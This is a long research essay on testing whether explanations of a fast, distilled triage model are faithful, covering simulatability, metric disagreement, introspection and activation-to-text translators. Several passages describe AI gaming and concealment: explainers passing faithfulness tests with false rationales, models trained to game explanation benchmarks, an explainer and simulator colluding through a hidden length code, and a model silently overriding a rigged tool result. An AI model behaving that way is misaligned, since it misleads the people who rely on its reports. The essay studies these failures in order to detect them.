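If both texts are equally convincing, the first one's persuasiveness is no evidence that it describes the student accurately. But comparing them gives the engineer a list of facts to test. The engineer changes each fact in the note and checks which account fits the student's answers. Suppose the answer changes to "urgent" when the note says she arrived by ambulance, but stays the same when a sore knee replaces the aching jaw. Then the student relied on her walking in and ignored her jaw, so the defence of "can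 wait" was right about one fact.

A variant keeps the decision the same and changes something that should not affect the explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five open language models to judge which of two summaries was better and explain their verdicts. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software, then swapped the labels, hid them or replaced them with meaningless badges.

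False labels changed the explanation even when the verdict stayed the same. The paper reports an average difference of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). The exact size is doubtful, because this is surprisingly high for two explanations of the same verdict and the paper's tests with other misleading cues found only 0.08–0.28. The verdict results are easier to interpret. When the researchers revealed the true labels after showing false ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases.

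Tapwal and colleagues reduced this to 5–22% by having the judges first write notes with quoted evidence, then base their scores and verdict only on those notes. Asking the judges to reason through a list of criteria hardly helped, leaving it at 76–82%. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

A hospital could similarly have its explainer record the relevant facts before being told the student's decision. The text would then depend less on what the explainer was told, but the explainer would gain no information about the student. Tapwal and colleagues likewise regard stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

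### Predicting the student's answers

Simulatability tests whether a rationale helps a simulator, which can be a person or another model, predict what the student will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on this idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

A rationale can help someone predict the student's answer by giving it away without explaining it, as "This patient must be seen immediately" does. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* by having the simulator make three predictions for each case: from the input alone, from the input and the explanation, and from the explanation alone. If the last prediction is right, they count the explanation as leaking the answer.

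Suppose an engineer edits the stroke patient's note in twenty ways. The student decides each version, and an explainer writes a rationale for each decision. A simulator then tries to predict the student's answers, with these invented results:

| Rationale | Notes | Right from the note alone | Right with the rationale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer | 15 | 9 | 15 | +0.40 |
| Does not | 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.20 |
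| All | 20 | 12 | 17 | +0.25 |

Without a correction, the rationales seem to raise accuracy by 25 percentage points. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the gains in the two groups, however many notes each contains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{15-9}{15} + \frac{2-3}{5}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 - 0.20) = 0.10.$$

Most of the apparent benefit disappears because the rationales that did not give away the answer made the simulator slightly worse.

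Twenty notes are far too few for a reliable score. One more correct prediction in the small group would double the score to 0.20. The problem is worse in practice, because Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. At 97%, an engineer would need about 1,000 notes to get 30 rationales that do not leak. The correction is also incomplete, since the gain of 0.40 in the leaking group still counts for half the score and could come entirely from the leaked answers.

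In Hase and colleagues' experiments, systems that wrote explanations for a known answer scored higher on simulatability than systems that explained without one. In some of these systems, the same network wrote the explanation and gave the answer, while in others the deciding network read explanations written by a separate network. Neither design matches a student that decides before any rationale is written. But the result is still a warning that label-conditioned rationales can score well on simulatability even though the explainer has no information about the student beyond its answer.

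A different design avoids most of the leakage. The simulator gets the original note, the student's answer and one rationale, and must predict the student's answers to edited notes. It already has the original answer, so a rationale that only repeats that answer doesn't help. This task is also closer to the engineer's question about how the student will treat other patients.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this design to compare several kinds of explanation. Three open language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy over 1,204 pairs of questions.

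| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution result rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own rationale, written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

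An attribution method picked out the influential sentences and words, and the models themselves wrote the texts in the last two rows. The chains of thought helped most, but a fast model has none, so only the other rows are relevant to it. Among those, a quoted sentence helped much more than a fluent text. A hospital that has measurements of its student may therefore do better to show the important part of the note than to have a language model rewrite it as smooth prose.

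Much of the benefit of the chains of thought probably came from the information they contained about the passage. Llama's chains added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. Similarly, a medical rationale could help a simulator by giving it general information about strokes, because the student may handle strokes as any competent model would. To find out what a rationale reveals about this particular student, the engineer should include edits where the student departs from good medical practice.

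Hong and Roth also measured simulatability another way, by training a smaller model to imitate the explained model and checking whether explanations helped it learn. The two measures broadly agreed about chains of thought, but their agreement about the templated attributions was weak or negative. The success of the quoted sentences may therefore not extend to every use.

### Graders that never test the student

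Having a strong language model score the rationale from 1 to 10, given the note and the decision, would take much less work but would measure only plausibility. Like an explainer given only the note and the decision, the grader has no information about which details the student used. Apart from chance variation, it must therefore give a rationale the same score whether the student relied on the droop or on the ambulance.

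*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in training. An evaluator that has access to only the final answer and the surface of the reasoning gives the same reward to reasoning that led to the answer and to reasoning invented to look as if it did.

Reading a rationale can still expose plain errors about the input. In Rastogi's study, about 32% of the specific reasons for rejecting a candidate cited as missing a fact that was in the profile. A grader could catch a rationale that mentions chest pain when the note has none. Text-only grading is therefore a sensible first filter, as long as nobody treats a high score as evidence of faithfulness.

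Inspecting a network's internal activity does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to write an explanation of a computer program, followed by tagged claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the input. They added a training objective that made the correct claims readable from the network's internal activity while it processed the explanation. A simple classifier then recovered the claims 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without the objective.

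The written explanations were still wrong. For a program that sorts a list, the tags gave the correct running time, but the prose described a program that adds up a list in a single pass. In a follow-up with GPT-2, the prose gave the right running time in about 18% of the cases reviewed, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Multiplying the weight of the added objective by 10,000 made no difference, because that objective acted on the network's internal activity and had no direct effect on the words.

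These models wrote their own explanations, but their training examples paired programs with explanations that did not match, so part of the failure came from the training data. Ananthula and Kumarappan also use "unfaithful" only to mean that the prose and the tags describe different programs. The result still matters for an explainer that receives a student's internal representation, because even if engineers can detect "ambulance" in the explainer's activity, they have to check whether the text mentions an ambulance.

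### Tests that rank explanations differently

Different tests can favour different explanations of the same decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small example. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign an importance to every feature, and the removal tests use the two features that each explanation ranks highest.

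| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the effects an explanation predicts and the effects observed, here from removing one feature at a time. The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest predicts those effects perfectly, but it scores worst on both other tests. Each explanation scores best on one test, and none of the results involves a measurement error.

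Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation means. A list of features could mean that the answer depended on them, that they were enough to produce it, or that changing each one would have a certain effect. They compare eight published criteria and conclude that developers should choose among them based on the explanation's purpose. Their analysis covers attributions and selected parts of the input, but the ambiguity is usually even greater in free text.

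They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty remains. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the applications.

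Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail when either of two factors is enough for a penalty. Changing one would then have no effect, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases.

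Tests of free-text rationales disagree as well. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two automated measures to rationales that four language models had written for themselves. The first gives the model the question with a rationale slightly edited to support another answer, and counts the original rationale as faithful if the model switches to that answer. The second averages three scores, including one from a similar test with a rewritten rationale. The two measures disagreed on about half of the rationales.

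Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-off. Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of the averaged scores as faithful, whereas the other measure had no quota. If the other measure passed three quarters of the rationales, the two would conflict on at least half of them, however well the underlying scores agreed. Both measures also share FaithLM's weakness, because they give the model a persuasive text and check whether its answer changes.

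When tests of explanations disagree, a vendor can advertise the one on which its explainer does best. A hospital should therefore decide what it needs to know before it sees any scores. If the stroke patient's family ask whether he would have got the same answer had a neighbour driven him, the hospital can change that one detail in his note and run the model again. The engineer also needs to know whether an ambulance alone is enough for "immediate", so she has to test the model on notes that mention an ambulance and little else.

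More precise rationales would also reduce the disagreement. "Because he came by ambulance" could be a claim about necessity, sufficiency or relative importance. "If he had walked in, the probability of 'immediate' would have been 0.35" is a single claim, and running the model on one edited note would confirm or refute it.

### Training an explainer to pass a test

Developers may want to use these tests as training rewards, so that an explainer learns to write rationales that pass. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a valid score can stop being valid when people build systems to maximise it. The score may have tracked quality among the original systems, but the new ones can raise it in other ways. Researchers call this Goodhart's law.

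FaithLM shows how an explainer could come to pass a faithfulness test with false rationales without any change to its weights. The software shows the explainer its earlier attempts and their scores and prompts it for a better rationale. It stops when the opposite of a rationale changes the target's answer or the attempts run out. If a false rationale has a 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$. The explainer can also exploit the test by writing general rules. The opposite of "Patients like this must be seen at once" is practically an instruction to choose another answer, so it may change the student's decision regardless of what that decision depended on. The paper reports higher scores on three datasets, but the search maximises that score, so the increase is weak evidence of greater faithfulness. The paper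 also finds that the rationales came closer to reference explanations, which is more independent evidence but may reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The explained model can also be adapted to the test. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by exploiting the unnatural inputs that deletion produces. The model's predictions and explanations on ordinary test inputs didn't change. A vendor could similarly train a triage student to return a low probability for any note with a gap in it, which would make every rationale seem comprehensive. Hsia and colleagues also defeated another set of measures, designed to prevent such tricks, by encoding the label in the explanation.

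Simulatability scores can be gamed in a similar way. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation of itself by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour. This is a better target than plausibility because it rewards accurate explanations even of foolish policies. For example, "I refuse every prompt that contains the word 'bomb'" would score well if it were true. But if developers train an explainer and a simulator together, the two could develop a private code in which long rationales mean "immediate" and short ones mean "can wait". Hase and colleagues trained explanations for simulatability with a penalty for giving away the answer, and improved their adjusted score in some settings.

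*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes precautions against several of these problems. Its test inserts something into the input and checks whether models mention it in their explanations more often when it changed their answer. The score is a correlation, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion gets zero. The researchers also check for differences in length that could work as a code, and for explanations that only copy words from the prompt.

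A hospital that trains an explainer for a fast student model should keep the student's weights fixed. It should also leave some kinds of edit and at least one other test out of the explainer's training, and include students with planted rules, whose real reasons are known. It should run the same tests on Wang's rival explainer, which has seen only the note and the answer. If the trained explainer does no better than the rival on the held-back edits, it has probably learned to pass the training test without learning how the student decides.

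## Whether a teacher knows its student better than an outsider does

A hospital that wants to train an explainer for its fast model has to choose a network to start from. The teacher seems a natural choice because the fast model, its student, learned from it. A teacher might outperform another explainer without having any special information about the student, only because it is better at medicine or because the hospital showed it more of the student's answers.

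Researchers call such special information privileged access. An explainer has privileged access to a model if it predicts or describes that model better than an equally able explainer with the same observations. Here the observations might be the stroke patient's note, the student's answer to it, and the student's answers to 500 edited notes. If the teacher predicts the student's answers to further edits no better than an unrelated model of equal ability, the hospital gains nothing by choosing the teacher as the explainer.

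### What each explainer could know

| Explainer | Information that others may lack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own network, with text output restored | Its internal activity during the decision | Its training never rewarded accurate reports |
| A teacher with the same original weights | The habits the student started with | Distillation has since changed the student |
| A separate teacher | What it tends to pass on to its students | It shares none of the student's weights |
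| A stronger unrelated model | Nothing about this student | It depends entirely on observations |

The student's own network could have the most information about its decision. For each token of the note, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. If the network then writes an explanation, each new token can draw on those activations, which may still contain traces of whatever influenced the decision. An outside model has no access to them unless an engineer provides it.

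A separate teacher has less of an advantage over an outsider than its role in training the student suggests. It produced the student's soft targets, but a model does not normally keep a record of its past outputs. If the hospital kept a log of the teacher's chains of thought, an unrelated model could read it just as well. The teacher's remaining advantage is that it tends to answer as the student does, so its own answer on an edited note is a reasonable guess at the student's.

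That guess fails where two students of the same teacher differ. If the hospital distils the teacher twice, one student may rely on the facial droop and the other on the ambulance. The teacher has the same relationship to both, so it can predict in advance only what they have in common. An explainer with access to a student's weights or activations does not have this limit.

Training for fast decisions may weaken even that explainer. GLiDE can no longer write text, so its developers would have to retrain it to explain anything. The SII-Decision models in *General Decision Models* can still write, because their decisions come from the ordinary scores for the first token of an answer. But their distillation rewarded only that first token, so it may have changed the activations in ways that improve decisions and make them harder for the rest of the network to report.

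A network's written answer can also differ from its one-pass answer. In Rastogi's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B switched its written choice to *The Hole in the Wall* after Rastogi added the missing year of death. When the model had to answer with a single letter, the added year raised the probability of that film only from 0.055 to 0.079, and an irrelevant sentence raised it more, to 0.089. The study made six comparisons of where a sentence was inserted, and in four of them the written answers and the single-letter probabilities pointed in opposite directions. A student with its text output restored might therefore explain the answer it would have written, which may differ from its one-pass decision.

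### Models that explain themselves

Felix Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one language model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. The researchers took its advantage as evidence of introspection because both models had learned from the same kind of records.

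*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to such comparisons because two models with different training data or designs may each predict themselves better even if neither introspects. A fair control would be a second model that closely resembles the first. The teacher's resemblance to the student would still make it useful to the hospital, but any equally similar model would be just as useful.

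*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of themselves with explanations borrowed from other models. The researchers gave 18 language models real records and asked questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would answer for a similar record that differed in at most two features. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

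$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

The researchers tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for the top three models in each family.

| Family of the explained model | Its own explanation | Borrowed explanation |
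|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, including Gemma 3. Gemma 3 models do not reason before answering, so access to a hidden chain of thought cannot explain the advantage. But explanations borrowed from other models gave 88–95% of the benefit. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, a lead of 3 points on this scale means about one more correct prediction in 100 cases.

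Borrowing an explanation from a model that gave the same answer is very close to the hospital's plan of attaching the teacher's reasons whenever teacher and student agree. The result suggests that such reasons would help someone predict the student, mostly because capable models respond to similar facts. But the models that supplied the explanations were explaining their own answers and had not studied the target model. An outside explainer that had seen the target's answers to many edited records might have helped as much as the target's own explanations. The experiment therefore does not establish the paper's conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs.

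About 5–15% of self-explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations reflect real introspection. It also warns against drawing conclusions from single runs, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured the effect of this randomness on Qwen3-32B. Even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have scored only 77.8%, but the model's explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Randomness should matter less for decision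 models, which return their probabilities directly.

### Explainers trained on measurements

A model that explains itself poorly when asked might do better after training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) kept a target model fixed and trained several explainer models to report measured facts about that model. One explainer was a copy of the target, similar to a hospital's student model with its text output restored.

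The experiment closest to triage used multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether the target, Qwen3-8B, would change its answer without the hint, and what the new answer would be.

| Explainer | Predictions right in every respect |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 8.9% |

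The untrained Qwen model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. A hospital that only switched its student's text output back on would probably get an equally poor account of what the student relied on.

The trained copy beats Llama by a large margin, 25 points, although the two explainers are similar in size. But the copy may succeed by working out how it would answer without the hint. This counts as privileged access, but it has limited use for an engineer who can delete the hint and run the student herself. The copy would be more valuable if it could identify influences she had not thought to test.

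Another experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative about teachers. They took features from Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. Each explainer received a feature as a list of numbers and had to describe what activates it. They also tested the explainers on the model's ordinary activations, which the explainers had not been trained on.

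| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with reference descriptions | Score on ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Both scores have a maximum of 100. The target's close relatives explained it about as well as it explained itself, while the much larger Llama model did worse, especially on ordinary activations. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. In support of this, the larger model scored only 12.6 on ordinary activations when the researchers did not first train a mapping between the two networks.

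If distillation works similarly, a teacher that started from the same weights could explain the student nearly as well as the student's own network, and a large separate teacher could do worse despite its greater ability. But none of these explainers had taught the target, and describing an internal feature is different from explaining a decision.

Explainers similar to the model they explained also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the available features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores when explaining itself, whereas Qwen3-8B, when explaining Llama, reached 24–66% of its own, lower final scores. A related explainer may therefore be most useful when the hospital has few measurements of its student.

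### Translating internal activity into text

Engineers can also give an explainer the student's activations and train it to put them into words. *LatentQA* describes training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know. But the explainer can guess a plausible answer from the question. An engineer who asks whether the student noticed the ambulance might get "yes" because ambulances often matter.

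Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both questions and known answers. They train two networks, which both start as copies of the target. A verbalizer receives one activation vector $h$, the list of numbers for one token at one layer, and writes a short text. A reconstructor receives only the text and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the measure of success is

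$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The researchers first trained both networks on summaries of ordinary text, which gave scores of about 0.3–0.4. Further training raised them to 0.6–0.8.

The translations can reveal causes of a model's behavior that the model never mentions. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal activity supported this.

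But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true text, because a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the patient is frightened" whenever the activations represent an ambulance, and "the patient is calm" otherwise. The reconstructor can learn this code and recover the activations perfectly, although every text is false.

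Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is evidence against codes based on odd wording or punctuation, but "frightened" would survive both changes. The texts also contained many false claims about what the target had read. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true.

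Even a true translation may not explain a decision. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks each claim in a translation separately, and distinguishes whether the claim is true of an activation from whether it describes how the network then uses that activation. If "ambulance" appears in a translation of the stroke patient's note, the student may have encoded the word without relying on it. The translator may not even have detected that the student encoded it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the objection that a translator could simply reproduce the text the target is reading.

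Interventions can show whether the translated content has any influence. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the translation of its activations mentioned a rabbit before it wrote that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the translation to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

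If an engineer suspects that the mention of an ambulance influenced the student's decision, editing the note is simpler and more reliable than editing the translation. Translation could help more with conclusions that do not appear in the note. For example, if "probable stroke" appeared in the translation for a note that mentions only a drooping face, she could replace that phrase with a harmless diagnosis, add the resulting difference to the student's activations, and see whether "immediate" became less likely. This would help her find out whether the student responds to the medical meaning of the symptoms or only to certain words.

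Training a new translator for every student would be expensive, so a hospital might hope to reuse one trained on the original network. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on 12 fine-tuned language models that gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Translators made for the original models named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that translators still worked on lightly fine-tuned models, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

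Blasi Núñez and colleagues then translated the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, which revealed the secret word for most models. The same subtraction might show what distillation changed in a student. The SII-Decision models would be good candidates because their developers released versions trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights. GLiDE would be harder to study this way because its developers also changed which tokens can draw on one another. The models in these translation experiments all write text, so the results may not apply to either kind of student.

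*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to develop monitoring that inspects their activations directly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited models, they used translations mainly to form hypotheses, which they then checked by other methods. A hospital should likewise use a translation to form hypotheses and then test them on the student.

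### An experiment for teachers and students

To test whether teachers have privileged access to their students, researchers would have to separate the effect of the teaching from the teacher's general ability. They could take two teachers, A and B, and distil one student from each on the same cases. They would then train each teacher to explain both students, using equal numbers of edited notes and the students' answers to them. Each teacher would write explanations for new notes, and a fixed simulator would use these to predict the students' answers to edits that neither teacher had seen.

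Write $s_{ij}$ for the simulator's accuracy when teacher $i$ explains the student of teacher $j$. A simple model of the results is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $u_i$ is the explaining ability of teacher $i$, and $v_j$ reflects how easy the student of teacher $j$ is to predict. The term $\delta_{ij}$ equals $\delta$ when a teacher explains its own student and is zero otherwise. Abilities and difficulties cancel in the combination

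$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{AA} + s_{BB} - s_{AB} - s_{BA}).$$

Suppose the results were as follows:

| Explainer | Student of A | Student of B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 78% | 70% |
| Teacher B | 74% | 72% |

Teacher A beats teacher B by 4 points on A's student. The formula gives $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(78 + 72 - 70 - 74) = 3$, so 3 of those points come from A explaining its own student and 1 from A's greater ability. A study with only A's student could not have separated these two effects.

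A positive $\delta$ could still mean only that teachers resemble their students. The researchers should include a control model that agrees with the student on ordinary notes as often as the teacher does, but had no part in training the student. If the control explains the student equally well, the teaching relationship adds nothing beyond the resemblance. They should also plant habits in some students that their teachers lack, such as answering "immediate" whenever the initials K.L. end the note. A teacher whose explanations describe only its own behavior would miss these habits.

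The same experiment can include the other explainers. Researchers would train a copy of each student to write explanations, leave the student unchanged, and give the copy the same observations as the teachers. Some teachers would share their student's original weights and others would not. Adding a stronger, unrelated model would test whether ability can make up for the lack of a relationship. All the explainers should also describe a student unrelated to any of them, which would give a common measure of ability.

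The differences may be small, so the test needs many notes. If two explainers each lead to about 75% correct predictions on separate sets of notes, measuring the difference with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes 3,750 notes per explainer. SII-Decision-27B could answer that many in about seven minutes. Training several students from each teacher is harder, but the test requires it because a single pair might differ by chance.

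The comparisons above don't answer this question. *Looking Inward* and Li and colleagues compare general language models rather than teachers and the students distilled from them, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes explanations only from models in other families. The SII-Decision developers have released their models, code and training data, which other researchers could use for much of the experiment.

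They should also vary how many of the student's answers each explainer sees, for example 10, 100 or 1,000. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a related explainer's advantage would be largest when it sees few answers. If an unrelated model caught up after 1,000 answers, the hospital could replace the teacher's special knowledge by questioning the student for less than two additional minutes.

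## Training a student so that its decisions depend on stated reasons

The explainers compared so far describe a student that has already been trained. A hospital that is still building its fast model can instead try to make the model's decisions depend on stated reasons. It can change what the student learns from its teacher, have the student write before it answers, or change the questions and instructions the student receives.

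### Rewarding the student for using the same evidence

When facial droop and the ambulance always occur together in the training notes, ordinary distillation can't distinguish a student that relies on one from a student that relies on the other. *Good Teachers Explain* adds a term to the loss that can:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(E_T, E_S)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the usual divergence between the two models' probabilities, $E_T$ and $E_S$ are attributions for the teacher and the student, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attributions count. The cosine compares two lists of scores and is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if their nonzero scores fall on entirely different parts of the input.

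In the two-cue example, each cue's score can be the amount it adds to the log-odds. For a patient with both cues, the teacher's scores are 6 for the droop and 0 for the ambulance.

| Student relies on | Scores (droop, ambulance) | Divergence from teacher | Added loss, before weighting by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droop | (6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both cues | (3, 3) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Ambulance | (0, 6) | 0 | 1 |

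The added term favours the student that relies on the droop, even though no training note separates the cues.

The researchers tested the method on photographs of birds. In the training pictures, water birds always appeared in front of water and land birds in front of land. The teacher was trained to look at the bird and ignore the background. The test pictures swapped the backgrounds, so a student that looked only at the background would get every picture wrong, and one that guessed would get half right. The ranges below cover four student designs.

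| Training | Accuracy on swapped backgrounds | Agreement with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 20.5–27.5% | 55.5–59.0% |
| With matched attributions | 32.2–37.8% | 64.4–68.7% |

Matching the attributions helped every student, but all of them did worse than guessing, so they must still have relied heavily on the background. The teacher got only 61.2% of these pictures right, compared with 99.0% of ordinary ones, and this method is unlikely to make a student less reliant on the background than its teacher.

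The benefit was also larger when training data were scarce. With 50 pictures per category from ImageNet, a large image collection, agreement with the teacher rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full collection, it rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%, and accuracy stayed at 71.8%.

A triage model would need scores for facts rather than pixels. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023) have the teacher explain its predictions in terms of groups of features. This would suit a note where several words describe one symptom. Their student models substantially outperformed ordinary distilled students of similar complexity.

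The main difficulty with a reasoning teacher is that computing its scores for a single note can take hours. A hospital would have to limit itself to a few edits per note and compute the scores once. *Good Teachers Explain* found that attributions computed once and reused throughout training still improved the students.

The finished student is as fast as before, but training guarantees nothing about an individual decision. It only rewards the student for having scores similar to the teacher's on the training notes. Those scores come from measurements of the teacher, not from its written reasons, so if the teacher relies on the ambulance without mentioning it, the student learns to do the same. Even a student with matching scores may follow a different rule, because KernelSHAP can give the same scores to a student that needs only one of two symptoms and a student that needs both.

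### Writing a rationale before the answer

A rationale written after the answer can't have affected it. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore trained students to write the rationale before the answer. They used a 20-billion-parameter language model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter model as the student, and tested them on questions that require general knowledge.

Two problems make it hard to train a student whose decisions depend on its stated reasons. First, teachers often write empty rationales. In a sample of 100 from GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Second, a student can learn to answer directly from the question and ignore the rationale it has just written.

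To improve the teacher's rationales, the researchers gave it the correct answer $a^*$ and compared its word choices with those it would make for a wrong answer $a'$. At each step, the software picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(t \mid q, a^*) + \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a^*)}{P(t \mid q, a')},$$

where $q$ is the question and both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. The second term favours words that fit the correct answer better than the wrong one. Asked to explain why the writer Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, the teacher had originally written that he is a Hindu. With this method, it wrote that he is an atheist. Human raters found that 63% of the new rationales supported the answer, up from 48%.

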